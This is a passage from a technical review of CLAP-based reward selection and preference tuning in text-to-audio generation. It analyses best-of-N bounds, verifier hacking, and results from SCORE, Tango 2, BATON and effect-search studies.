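*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers on language models treat it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The gap is small when a model rarely produces the same output twice, so the formula should be nearly exact for audio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, and Beirami and colleagues say this bound also covers continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

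The density $Nu^{N-1}$ is never greater than N, so selection can't make any kind of clip more than N times as common as it was, or introduce a fault that the generator never had. But it can turn a fairly common fault into the usual result. Suppose CLAP always scores clips with stacked sounds highest. The best of five will then be a stacked clip whenever at least one of the five is stacked. This happens 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵) if 1% of the generator's clips are stacked, and 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if 20% are.

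### Choosing by CLAP on AudioCaps

In *SCORE*, Jung and colleagues applied several selection rules to EzAudio, a diffusion generator, using 944 prompts from the AudioCaps test set. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| How the clips were chosen | FD (lower is better) | CLAP | AQAScore (%) | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 18.87 ± 0.37 | 0.65 | 90.05 ± 0.47 | 5.73 ± 0.24 |
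| Best-of-N by CLAP | 15.75 ± 0.55 | 0.72 | 91.57 ± 1.36 | 5.81 ± 0.01 |
| Best-of-N by PQ | 17.74 ± 0.78 | 0.67 | 89.49 ± 0.45 | 6.32 ± 0.02 |
| Best-of-N by both, using ranks | 16.89 ± 0.75 | 0.70 | 91.11 ± 0.75 | 6.21 ± 0.01 |
| Best-of-N by both, standardised | 17.24 ± 0.63 | 0.71 | 91.43 ± 0.24 | 6.21 ± 0.02 |
| Evolutionary search, 25% CLAP | 16.54 ± 0.10 | 0.69 | 90.61 ± 0.40 | 6.47 ± 0.02 |
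| Evolutionary search, 50% CLAP | 15.75 ± 0.40 | 0.72 | 91.63 ± 0.53 | 6.34 ± 0.02 |
| Evolutionary search, 75% CLAP | 15.16 ± 0.26 | 0.74 | 92.35 ± 0.63 | 6.09 ± 0.04 |

Jung and colleagues say that guidance by a single reward leads to "verifier hacking", where a verifier is any model that scores the candidates. The term comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Ma, Tong and colleagues selected generated images by how confidently CLIP or another vision model assigned them to the requested class. As they searched through more candidates, the selected images became less varied and eventually collapsed towards a few types. *SCORE* uses the term more broadly, for any loss of performance from relying too much on one objective.

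By that definition, the table shows no verifier hacking when CLAP chooses the clips. Choosing by CLAP improved every average, including the inception score and the ratings for content usefulness and enjoyment, which the table leaves out. Some of these gains are uncertain. PQ rose by 0.08, less than the unselected runs' standard deviation of 0.24, and AQAScore rose by only slightly more than its spread. The CLAP score was expected to rise because CLAP both chose and scored the clips. FD fell by much more than its spread, to the lowest value of any best-of-N rule. However, public CLAP models were trained on AudioCaps recordings, so choosing by CLAP may favour clips that resemble the reference set for reasons a listener wouldn't care about.

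Jung and colleagues' specific evidence for hacking concerns the other reward, PQ. When they chose outputs by PQ, the CLAP score rose but AQAScore fell from 90.05% to 89.49%. This 0.56-point drop is about the size of the spread between runs, and three runs are too few to rule out chance. AQAScore is also not a much better judge than CLAP. *SCORE* computes it with Audio Flamingo 3, an audio language model. When Kuan and colleagues tested that model on the PAM ratings, its rank correlation with listeners was 0.538, compared with 0.477 for the best CLAP checkpoint.

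The table does support a more modest criticism, that choosing by CLAP leaves production quality roughly unchanged. Jung and colleagues did not run a listening test, so it is unclear whether people would notice either the better match or the unchanged quality.

### Standardising and combining rewards

If CLAP selection does little for quality, an obvious remedy is to select for quality as well. Simply adding the two scores doesn't work, because PQ varies much more than CLAP does. *SCORE* first subtracts each reward's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, both measured on training data, and then takes a weighted sum:

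$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \text{reward}=\alpha\,z_{CLAP}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{PQ}.$$

Suppose CLAP scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and PQ scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Clip A scores 0.6 on CLAP and 5.6 on PQ, so its standardised scores are 1 and −0.5. Clip B scores 0.45 and 6.8, which become −0.5 and 1. With α = 0.5 the clips tie at 0.25, and with α = 0.75 clip A wins by 0.625 to −0.125. Adding the raw scores would have made clip B win by 7.25 to 6.2, because the clips' PQ scores differ by much more than their CLAP scores.

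Under best-of-N, this method did about as well as the older one of averaging each clip's ranks. The differences were larger under evolutionary search, which applies the reward several times while the clips are forming:

1. The generator starts several clips from different random noise and partly removes the noise.
2. At preset stages, the reward models score an estimate of what each clip will become.
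3. The search discards low-scoring clips and replaces them with copies of high-scoring ones, each changed slightly by a little added noise.
4. The generator carries on, and after the last step the search keeps the clip with the highest reward.

The candidates are no longer independent draws from the generator, so the best-of-N bound doesn't apply. With equal weights, the search matched the CLAP score from selecting on CLAP alone and raised PQ to 6.34. As intended, adjusting α to put more weight on CLAP raised CLAP scores and lowered PQ.

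FD improved from 16.54 to 15.16 as the weight on CLAP increased, whereas one would expect it to worsen if CLAP were pulling the clips away from realistic audio. Jung and colleagues write that even at 75% CLAP their method avoids "the quality collapse observed in the single-objective case". But their table shows no such collapse. Best-of-N by CLAP alone had a PQ of 5.81, slightly above that of the unselected clips. They report no evolutionary search with CLAP alone, which would have better tested whether the second reward was needed.

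*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (Jung, Rho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on video with sound, suggests why that test matters. It searched with a reward for synchronisation between sound and picture. With the JavisDiT generator, best-of-N on this reward slightly improved all three measures of how well the video matched the text. Evolutionary search on the same reward raised synchronisation further but pushed all three text measures slightly below their starting values. One of these measures was 0.852 without search, 0.865 with best-of-N and 0.841 with evolutionary search. The reward was not CLAP and the declines are small, but they suggest that a reward that is harmless for selection can still do harm under a stronger search.

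### Choosing from more candidates

Hung and colleagues tested CLAP as a best-of-N reward by varying how many candidates TangoFlux and Tango 2 generated, again using separate CLAP checkpoints for ranking and evaluation.

| N | Divergence bound (nats) | TangoFlux: CLAP | TangoFlux: FD | Tango 2: CLAP | Tango 2: FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.480 | 75.0 | 0.447 | 108.4 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.494 | 74.3 | 0.467 | 108.8 |
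| 10 | 1.40 | 0.499 | 75.8 | 0.474 | 108.4 |
| 15 | 1.77 | 0.502 | 75.1 | 0.473 | 108.7 |

Label divergence improved somewhat, though not steadily, from 1.15 to 1.11 for TangoFlux and from 1.11 to 1.06 for Tango 2. Because FD stayed flat, Hung and colleagues concluded that CLAP finds better-aligned clips without reducing diversity or quality.

If the ranking checkpoint had quirks that the evaluating checkpoint did not share, the evaluated score should lag behind the ranking score as N grows. For a normal distribution, the best of 5, 10 and 15 draws lies on average 1.16, 1.54 and 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. TangoFlux's gains of 0.014, 0.019 and 0.022 grow in almost the same proportion, so there is no sign of a lag up to N = 15. Tango 2's gain stops growing after ten clips, but the difference is too small to mean much. The comparison can't reveal weaknesses that both checkpoints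 share.

The flat FD also contrasts with the clear fall in *SCORE*. This may be because Hung and colleagues' two generators had already trained on pairs ranked by CLAP, leaving less for selection to correct. The studies also used different generators and may have used different audio features, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

The largest search was for a different task, restoring the high frequencies missing from a recording. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model for this and chose among 120 candidates (a bound of 3.80 nats). For recordings with content only up to 4 kHz, choosing by CLAP raised the automatic aesthetics rating from 6.57 to 6.80 for music and from 4.22 to 4.39 for sound effects, and brought both closer to the true recordings. With 8 kHz inputs, choosing by CLAP moved the sound effects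 slightly further from the true recordings. The input already determines which sounds occur and when, so this task leaves little room for event stacking.

Jin and colleagues do report verifier hacking for speech. When they chose candidates by aesthetics or by similarity to the speaker's voice, a speech recogniser's error rate stopped improving or began to rise again beyond about 8 to 16 candidates. That fits the definition of reward overoptimization, though the damage was limited. With all 120 candidates, the error rates were 14.4% and 16.1%, well below the 26.3% they measured without search.

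None of these experiments with CLAP asked listeners to compare chosen clips with unchosen ones. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) includes such a test for music. Listeners compared clips that a reward model picked from one, three or ten candidates, but that model was trained on human preferences.

### Filtering by a fixed threshold

A developer can also keep generating until a clip passes a minimum CLAP score, instead of choosing the best of a fixed number. If a share p of clips passes, the divergence from the original output distribution is log(1/p), so a strict threshold can select more strongly for CLAP score than best-of-N with a small N.

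The winner of a 2023 challenge in Foley synthesis (sound effects for film and video) filtered the output of AudioLDM in this way. In *Latent CLAP Loss for Better Foley Sound Synthesis*, Karchkhadze, Salami Kavaki and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid discarding so many clips, and found that generation was about ten times faster without the filter. If that reflects a pass rate of about one in ten, the filter's divergence was around 2.3 nats. They instead fine-tuned the generator so that the CLAP vectors of its clips moved closer to those of real recordings, then tested four versions of the generator with and without the filter.

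Filtering lowered the average FAD for three versions, for example from 8.74 to 8.52 for the simplest, but raised it from 6.52 to 7.05 for the version that combined the new loss with an extra tuning layer. About 90% of this increase came from one of the seven sound classes, moving motor vehicles, where FAD rose from 7.3 to 10.7. This class had the strictest threshold, a CLAP score of 0.75 compared with 0.2 or less for the others.

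The threshold may have kept only the most typical engine sounds and lost variety, which FAD penalises. Filtering also raised the motor vehicle FAD in two of the other versions, but lowered it from 16.14 to 10.91 in the remaining one. With 100 clips per class, some of these differences may be noise.

In Karchkhadze and colleagues' listening test, generated clips scored higher than real recordings despite having a higher, and therefore worse, FAD. Listeners rated unfiltered clips from the version with the new loss and the tuning layer at 6.40 out of 10 for quality and 7.03 for fit to the class, compared with 5.55 and 6.03 for real recordings. Karchkhadze and colleagues suggest that the generated clips were cleaner and had clearer features of their class. A slightly exaggerated dog bark might do well in such a test, because listeners heard each sound on its own and judged how well it fitted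 a one-word category.

### Searching directly over audio effects

The methods described so far choose among clips that a generator is likely to produce, or make small changes to them. Text-guided audio effects have no such limit. The user provides a recording and a description such as "warm" or "like an old telephone", and the software searches for effect settings that give the result a high CLAP score. It can choose settings that ruin the sound if they raise the score.

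Chu, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024), in *Text2FX*, adjusted an equaliser and a reverb by gradient descent, changing the settings a little in the direction that improved a CLAP-based objective and repeating this 600 times. They compared two objectives. With a for the vector of the original recording, a′ for the processed one, t for the description and t̄ for a contrasting description such as "not warm", the quantities to maximise are

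$$\text{cosine: }\cos(a',\,t),\qquad \text{directional: }\cos(a'-a,\;t-\bar t).$$

The cosine version brings the sound as close as possible to the text. Chu and colleagues expected this might change the content, for instance by raising the volume, when the user only wanted a different tone. The directional version instead matches the change in the sound to the change in meaning from "not warm" to "warm", so anything the two descriptions have in common cancels out.

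Listeners rated how far each result had moved towards the description. For the equaliser, 48% of ratings were positive with the cosine version and 45% with the directional one, compared with 22% for random settings. For reverb, CLAP added little, with 52% and 53% for the two CLAP versions and 49% for random settings. On average, the directional version moved the sound the right way in 10 of 12 groups of prompts, and the cosine version in 5. The cosine results also varied more, from very good for some groups to very poor for others.

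Ki, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FxSearcher*, gave the search more freedom. Their system controls six effects, including distortion, pitch shifting and a "bitcrusher" that deliberately degrades the signal. It tries up to 100 combinations of settings, using the earlier scores to predict which combination to try next. Ki and colleagues found that searching for the description alone often produced overprocessed audio, so they subtracted a second CLAP score:

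$$S_{final}=S_{target}-S_{guide}.$$

The guiding text is "A harsh, distorted, muddy, unclear, oversaturated, unpleasant sound." The formula subtracts the match with this text, so a setting that raises the match with the user's description by 0.05 but the match with this text by 0.08 now lowers the final score. Subtraction also avoids the need for the word "not", which CLAP handles badly.

Ki and colleagues needed this guard, which suggests that an unguarded search drifts towards harsh sound, and their ablation supports this. Removing the guard raised the CLAP score for the user's description from 0.456 to 0.482. However, sixteen listeners also rated how well the sound matched the text, which is what a CLAP score is supposed to measure, and their ratings fell from 3.47 to 2.99 out of 5. A speech recogniser's error rate on the processed speech rose from 37.5% to 53.0%, and FAD rose from 11.23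 to 14.19. This is a clear case of reward overoptimization, and neither *SCORE* nor *TangoFlux* found anything like it when CLAP only selected clips.

This evidence is limited because the listening test was small and Google's Gemini model, used as a second judge, chose the guarded version in only 51.3% of comparisons. Some of the recogniser's errors also reflect the requested effect, since a voice that should sound like a broken radio ought to be harder to understand. Ki and colleagues also compared FxSearcher with Text2FX, which had higher CLAP scores but lower listener ratings for both speech and instruments. For speech, Text2FX scored 0.527 on CLAP compared with FxSearcher's 0.447, and listeners rated it 2.28 compared with 3.48. Text2FX also uses a narrower set of effects, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm came from pushing the CLAP score higher.

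The penalty for harshness works because CLAP can partly recognise harshness from a description. It would also penalise a distorted guitar when the user wanted one. A similar penalty for "sounds that overlap when they should take turns" would probably do little, because CLAP is barely sensitive to the order of sounds.

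## How do Tango 2 and BATON use CLAP, and what happened to their audio?

Using CLAP only to select clips leaves the generator unchanged. Tango 2 and BATON, both from 2024, instead retrained the generator Tango. Listeners rated both retrained models higher than the original for sound quality and relevance to the prompt. But both models' Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) also rose, which normally means that the audio has become less like real recordings. CLAP could be responsible for either change, and both studies include side experiments that help narrow down its role.

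Tango doesn't use CLAP to read prompts. Its text encoder is a language model called FLAN-T5. One feature of its original training does bear on event stacking, however. To get more training data, Tango's developers overlaid pairs of recordings and joined their captions. They balanced the two recordings so that neither drowned out the other:

$$x_{mix}=\frac{p\,x_1+(1-p)\,x_2}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(G_1-G_2)/20}}$$

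G₁ and G₂ are the sound levels of the two recordings. If the first is 20 decibels louder, p is 1/11, so the quieter recording gets ten times the weight. Tango had therefore learned, before any tuning with CLAP, that a prompt naming two sounds can call for both at once and equally loud. If Tango 2 or BATON stacks sounds, CLAP can explain only the increase over Tango.

### How Tango 2 made its preference pairs

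Majumder and colleagues produced their pairs automatically. They sorted the AudioCaps training captions into 200 clusters by meaning and took 70 from each, which gave 14,000 varied prompts. Tango then made clips in three ways:

1. **Repeated generation.** Tango made four clips for the same prompt. In one version all four took 50 denoising steps, and in the other they took 5, 25, 50 and 100. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the winner, and each of the other three became a loser.
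2. **Wrong sounds.** GPT-4 rewrote each caption five times so that it stayed close to the original but was partly wrong. "People cheering and race cars racing by" became, for example, "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". Tango made one clip from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption.
3. **Wrong timing.** For captions containing "while", "before", "after", "then" or "followed", GPT-4 changed the order of events, or added or removed one. Tango again made a clip from each version.

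With the second and third methods, only the clip from the original caption could be the preferred one. Majumder and colleagues discarded the pair if the other clip had a higher CLAP score for that caption.

The remaining pairs then had to pass a filter that used two LAION-CLAP checkpoints. A pair survived only if it met every condition on both:

| Condition | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
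|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | at least 0.45 | at least 0.60 |
| Loser's score | at least 0.40 | at least 0 |
| Difference | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

For example, a pair passes if the winner and loser score 0.55 and 0.45 on the first checkpoint and 0.70 and 0.40 on the second. If the loser scored 0.38 on the first checkpoint, the pair would fail, even though the gap between the two clips would be larger. Majumder and colleagues wanted losers that were close to the prompt but still clearly worse than the winner. The second checkpoint guards against errors specific to the first, but not against weaknesses they share.

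The result was Audio-alpaca, a dataset of 15,025 pairs:

| Source of the pair | Pairs | Mean winner score | Mean loser score | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated generation, different numbers of steps | 3,004 | 0.645 | 0.447 | 0.198 |
| Repeated generation, same number of steps | 2,725 | 0.647 | 0.494 | 0.153 |
| Wrong sounds | 4,544 | 0.641 | 0.425 | 0.216 |
| Wrong timing | 4,752 | 0.649 | 0.458 | 0.191 |
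| All | 15,025 | 0.645 | 0.452 | 0.193 |

If every prompt went through both versions of repeated generation, that method alone produced 84,000 candidate pairs, and the filter kept about 7% of them.

Majumder and colleagues first trained Tango for one epoch on the winning clips with ordinary fine-tuning, then for four epochs on the pairs with DPO. The DPO loss has the same form as the one for flow matching, except that ℓ is the error in predicting noise. They did not test the two stages separately, so some of the changes in Tango 2 may come from imitating clips with high CLAP scores rather than from DPO.

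### How much of the training signal comes from CLAP

CLAP scores alone determine the winner in 38% of the pairs, those from repeated generation. In the other 62%, the rewritten prompt determines which clip can win, and CLAP scores can only rule out the pair. Tango 2 is therefore a weaker test of what happens when a generator follows CLAP than its many CLAP thresholds might suggest. The thresholds could still favour stacking. If sounds that fill the whole clip score higher, as the toy model predicts, stacked winners would reach the 0.60 threshold more easily than winners with pauses.

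The pairs with wrong timing only partly target CLAP's insensitivity to order. Majumder and colleagues list GPT-4's five rewrites of "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off". Two reverse the order. Two others keep the order but replace the man with a woman or the sewing machine with a blender. The fifth, "The sound of a sewing machine is heard after a man's voice", is still correct.

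Filtering pairs by CLAP score probably weakened the training signal about order further. If two clips differ only in the order of their sounds, CLAP should give them similar scores, so the pair should usually fall below the minimum score difference and be removed. The timing pairs that passed the filter differ by 0.191 on average, while swapping one sound for another in Kuan and Lee's controlled mixtures changed the score by only 0.072. Most of the pairs that passed therefore probably differ in more than order, for instance in which sounds are present or how clearly they can be heard.

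Tango 2 may have learned about sound quality, which a CLAP score barely measures, from the pairs whose clips were generated with different numbers of steps. A clip made in only 5 steps is likely to still be noisy, and Majumder and colleagues list a high noise level among the flaws they wanted losers to have. Losers in this group scored 0.447 on average, compared with 0.494 when all clips took 50 steps, as expected if the 5-step clip often lost. Up to a fifth of Audio-alpaca could therefore have rewarded cleaner audio directly. This is an inference, since no experiment left out only these pairs, but it could explain better quality ratings even if CLAP scores didn't reflect quality.

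Hung and colleagues later found that TangoFlux scored better on all three automatic metrics they used when trained on their own CLAP-ranked pairs than when trained on Audio-alpaca or BATON's data. *T2A-Feedback* (2025) introduced a larger dataset of 249,000 clips for 41,000 prompts and scored it with three automatic pipelines, which correlated better with human preferences than other metrics did.

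### What changed in Tango 2

The table compares Tango with Tango 2 on the AudioCaps test set and on parts of it. The first number in each cell is for Tango.

| Prompts | FAD | Label divergence | CLAP | Quality rating | Relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.51 → 2.69 | 1.15 → 1.12 | 0.54 → 0.57 | 3.81 → 3.99 | 3.77 → 4.07 |
| Several events | 2.69 → 2.60 | 1.16 → 1.11 | 0.54 → 0.57 | 3.83 → 3.99 | 3.80 → 4.07 |
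| One event | 7.52 → 5.48 | 1.01 → 1.00 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 3.67 → 3.95 | 3.49 → 4.10 |
| With timing | 2.55 → 3.29 | 1.16 → 1.07 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 3.83 → 3.92 | 3.67 → 3.99 |
| Without timing | 3.04 → 2.84 | 1.15 → 1.16 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 3.78 → 4.05 | 3.88 → 4.16 |

FAD got about 7% worse, while nearly every other metric improved. The inception score rose from 7.87 to 9.09, which could reflect clearer and more varied sounds, or exaggerated ones. The higher CLAP score is weak evidence of better audio, because CLAP scores helped determine the training pairs.

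FAD didn't match listeners' ratings of other generators either. The large version of AudioLDM 2 had a better FAD (2.11) than either Tango model, but listeners gave it the lowest ratings for quality (3.56) and relevance (3.19). A small rise in FAD is therefore poor evidence that Tango 2 sounds worse.

Tango 2's FAD fell both for prompts with one event and for prompts with several, yet it rose for the full set. This can happen because FAD compares whole distributions rather than averaging over clips. Suppose a generator's average on some audio feature is 2 too high for half of the prompts and 2 too low for the other half. The errors cancel, so the overall average is right. If training leaves both averages 1 too high, each half improves, but the overall average is now off by 1. Something like this may have happened with Tango 2, in which case the rise in overall FAD doesn't mean that typical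 clips became less realistic.

The increase from 2.55 to 3.29 for prompts with timing may reflect event stacking, which would do the most damage here because these prompts ask for sounds in a particular order or at the same time. Two other results fit stacking. Listeners' quality ratings improved less for these prompts than for any other group, by 0.09, while label divergence, which largely ignores when sounds play, improved more. But the same numbers would result if Tango 2 included more of the requested sounds, in the right order, and made them cleaner than those in AudioCaps recordings. Relevance ratings for these prompts rose by 0.32, so any stacking did not cancel the benefit that listeners heard.

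A separate test of timing found little change in either direction. Majumder and colleagues used AudioTime, a benchmark whose prompts specify when sounds should occur, how long they should last and how often. An automatic tool measured the errors:

| Measure | Tango | Tango 2 | Tango 2 without the timing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order errors (lower is better) | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Errors in duration (lower is better) | 3.535 | 3.586 | 3.630 |
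| Errors in number of occurrences (lower is better) | 1.611 | 1.548 | 1.577 |
| Correct start and end times (higher is better) | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.588 |

After tuning, the error in number fell and the error in duration rose by only 1.4%. Both should have risen if tuning had taught the generator to repeat the named sounds or let them run on, so this is the study's best evidence against strong exaggeration of that kind. The result for order is less informative. Tango already failed 88% of the order tests, so even a large increase in stacking could have added few new errors.

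### Which pairs made the difference

Majumder and colleagues also trained versions of Tango 2 on parts of Audio-alpaca. The numbers of pairs below follow from the dataset's composition.

| Pairs used in training | Number | FAD | Inception score | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tango) | 0 | 2.51 | 7.87 | 0.54 |
| Repeated generation | 5,729 | 2.64 | 8.06 | 0.54 |
| Wrong sounds and wrong timing | 9,296 | 2.47 | 8.58 | 0.56 |
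| Repeated generation and wrong sounds | 10,273 | 2.46 | 8.63 | 0.56 |
| Repeated generation and wrong timing | 10,481 | 2.28 | 8.38 | 0.55 |
| All (Tango 2) | 15,025 | 2.69 | 9.09 | 0.57 |

Exploitation of CLAP should be easiest to see in the version of Tango 2 trained only on repeated generation, where CLAP picked every winner. That version's FAD worsened to 2.64, but its CLAP score stayed at 0.54, and learning to exploit CLAP should also have raised that score. Most of the gain in the CLAP score seems to require pairs in which GPT-4's rewriting decided the winner.

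The FAD values follow no clear pattern. Three versions trained on only part of the dataset had a lower FAD than Tango, while Tango 2, trained on the full dataset, had a higher one. The trained versions differ by up to 0.41, more than twice the 0.18 by which Tango 2 exceeds Tango. Only one value is reported for each version, so chance could account for much of this variation.

The inception score and the CLAP score roughly follow the number of pairs. If every version went through its pairs the same number of times, the versions with more pairs also received more updates and could move further from the original generator. The ablation can't separate the effect of more training from that of different pairs.

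### BATON's reward is a classifier built on CLAP

*BATON* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from human judgments. CLAP only supplies the vectors from which a second model predicts human judgments, so BATON does not maximise the CLAP score.

Liao and colleagues took the 200 most frequent sound labels in AudioCaps, drew groups of two or three at random and had GPT-4 write a caption for each group, such as "A baby cries while waves crash onto the shore". Tango made five clips for each of 962 captions. Annotators judged 2,763 of the 4,810 clips with a yes or no, or skipped a clip if they were unsure.

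| | Clips | Good match | Poor match | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sounds ("integrity" task) | 1,431 | 56.1% | 28.4% | 15.5% |
| Three sounds ("temporal" task) | 1,332 | 37.8% | 59.4% | 2.8% |

For the two-sound task, Liao and colleagues told annotators to check only that both sounds were present and to ignore order and frequency. GPT-4 could join the two sounds in a prompt with "then" or "followed by", so a clip that played both at once would count as a good match even if the prompt called for one after the other. These human labels thus have much the same weakness as CLAP. For the three-sound task, all the sounds had to be present and in the right order, so those labels could penalise stacking.

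The reward model takes the CLAP vector of the caption, f_t(c), and that of the clip, f_a(x), joins them end to end and passes them through a small neural network:

$$r(c,x)=\mathrm{MLP}\big([\,f_t(c)\,;\,f_a(x)\,]\big)$$

The output lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely an annotator is to approve the clip. Unlike a cosine, the model can give more weight to directions in the CLAP space that help predict the labels and ignore the rest. A correction like this was needed because raw CLAP scores often rank a clip that BATON's annotators rejected above one they approved.

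It is less clear how much better the classifier does. Liao and colleagues tested it on 120 new text-audio pairs for each task and point out that its predictions cluster near 0 and 1. This shows that the predictions are confident, but not that they are correct.

The reward then weights the usual denoising loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{orig}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big]$$

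A clip with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with 0.1. The second term is the ordinary loss on about 2,500 of Tango's original training clips, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly this term restrains the generator. This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. BATON gives poor clips little weight, whereas DPO moves the generator away from losing clips.

This makes BATON's training pressure mild in principle. Minimising the first term alone would lead to a distribution proportional to r(c,x)·p(x|c), where p is the original generator. Liao and colleagues motivate the method with exp(r) as the factor, but their final loss uses r itself. With rewards close to 0 or 1, the target is nearly the same as Tango's output with every clip that annotators would reject removed. Excluding skipped clips, annotators approved 66% of the two-sound clips and 39% of the three-sound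 clips. Filtering at an approval rate a gives a divergence of log(1/a) from the original output, which is about 0.41 nats for two sounds and 0.94 for three. The second figure is about the same as for choosing the best of six clips. A real training run can miss its target, particularly with so few clips.

### What changed in BATON

Liao and colleagues tested BATON on AudioCaps prompts with several sounds, 148 with two and 165 with three. Tango's result again comes first.

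| Measure | Two sounds | Three sounds |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | 33.0% → 35.3% | 35.9% → 41.9% |
| FAD | 2.81 → 3.02 | 4.02 → 4.31 |
| FD (PANNs features) | 36.79 → 38.54 | 36.86 → 36.19 |
| Label divergence | 1.03 → 1.11 | 1.16 → 1.13 |
| Inception score | 4.78 → 5.07 | 4.46 → 4.88 |
| Quality rating | 4.05 → 4.55 | 4.15 → 4.68 |
| Relevance rating | 3.70 → 4.42 | 3.83 → 4.41 |

These scores can't be compared with those of Tango 2, since the same generator, Tango, has a CLAP score of 0.54 in one study and about 0.35 in the other.

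Liao and colleagues consider FD with PANNs features the more reliable of the two Fréchet distances, because PANNs recognises all the sound classes in their training prompts. FD improved slightly for prompts with three sounds, so the apparent decline disappears by that measure. It remains for prompts with two sounds, where both distances and the label divergence got worse.

The CLAP score may have risen because the generator learned to exploit CLAP's vectors through the reward model, but one ablation makes this less likely. When Liao and colleagues replaced CLAP's text encoder in the reward model with FLAN-T5, the tuned generator still reached 40.9% on three sounds, only a point below the full version and five points above Tango. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on how CLAP encodes the prompt, though it may still depend on how CLAP encodes audio.

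The quality ratings are harder to explain, because they rose by about half a point on both tasks although annotators had judged only the presence and order of sounds. Listeners may rate sound quality more generously when they hear everything in the prompt. Annotators may also have approved clips more often when the sounds were clear enough to recognise, which would mean that BATON learned from the cleaner part of Tango's output. If so, the labels may have favoured prominent sounds too, since an annotator who missed a dog barking faintly in the distance would have rejected the clip. Human judgments could then push a generator towards exaggerating sounds, much as CLAP might.

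### Did the reward make FAD worse?

BATON's higher FAD may come from its training data rather than the reward. The generator was trained on clips that Tango had made, and imitating them could reinforce Tango's artefacts. To separate the effect of the data from that of human feedback, Liao and colleagues also trained on the clips without weights, so that good and poor matches counted equally. They ran these tests only on the three-sound prompts.

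| Training clips | Weighted by preference? | FD | FAD | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tango) | – | 36.86 | 4.02 | 35.9% |
| Original data only | no | 37.06 | 4.08 | 36.1% |
| Original data and human-annotated clips | no | 37.78 | 4.49 | 36.2% |
| Original data and all synthetic clips | no | 37.23 | 4.09 | 37.5% |
| Human-annotated clips | yes | 37.95 | 4.80 | 38.8% |
| Clips scored by the reward model | yes | 37.50 | 4.52 | 38.8% |
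| All synthetic clips (BATON) | yes | 36.19 | 4.31 | 41.9% |

The preference weights raised FAD from 4.09, when training used the same clips without weights (fourth row), to BATON's 4.31. That increase of 0.22 is most of the total rise of 0.29. The weights also raised FAD when training used only the human-annotated clips, from 4.49 to 4.80. The unweighted 4.49 (third row) is higher than BATON's 4.31, but comparing the two is less fair because BATON used all the synthetic clips.

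So the reward may well have contributed, but these numbers aren't enough to tell. Adding more unweighted clips lowered FAD from 4.49 to 4.09 for no obvious reason, and that change is larger than either of the changes that accompanied the weights. FD doesn't support the case against the reward either, since with all the synthetic clips it was 37.23 without weights and 36.19 with them.

If the reward were damaging the audio, raising β, which strengthens the pull towards the original data, should limit the damage and reduce the gain in CLAP score. The results on two-sound prompts partly fit this. As β rose from 0.25 to 1, FD improved from 40.23 to 37.78, and the CLAP score fell from 35.7% to 34.2%, though not steadily. But with β = 1, FAD was 2.56, better than Tango's 2.81, and the CLAP score was still higher than Tango's, so at least for these prompts, a higher CLAP score didn't require a worse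 FAD.

For three-sound prompts, by contrast, the CLAP score was highest at β = 0.5, and removing the restraint altogether lowered it from 41.9% to 39.7%. A generator that was learning to exploit CLAP would be expected to score higher without the restraint. During training, the score on these prompts rose quickly, dropped and then recovered slightly. Overfitting to a small set of clips would explain this pattern better than reward exploitation does. Liao and colleagues did not publish listener ratings for the other values of β, so it is unknown whether listeners would have preferred the version with the best FAD.

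### What the listening tests could detect

Neither study shows reward overoptimization as defined earlier, because listeners' ratings rose with the CLAP score. At these levels of training, using CLAP to filter pairs or to supply a classifier's input seems to have done more good than harm. But the listening tests were poorly suited to finding stacked or exaggerated sounds, so the audio could have had these faults even though overall ratings improved.

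Tango 2's listening test was small, with at least four people rating each clip for 50 random prompts, or about 200 ratings per generator. If single ratings typically differ from the average by one point and are independent, the difference between two generators has a standard error of about 0.1. The 0.30 gain in relevance is then fairly convincing, but the 0.18 gain in quality is less than two standard errors. Results for parts of the test set are even less certain. The published averages imply that only about half a dozen of the 50 prompts named a single event, so the large gain in relevance for those prompts, from 3.49 to 4.10, is based on very few clips.

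BATON's test had 40 listeners in two groups, and the reported margins were only 0.05 to 0.08. The quality ratings for AudioLDM 2 differ between the paper's two versions: they are 3.33 and 3.19 in the preprint, but 3.93 and 3.98 in the proceedings. The ratings for Tango and BATON are the same in both.

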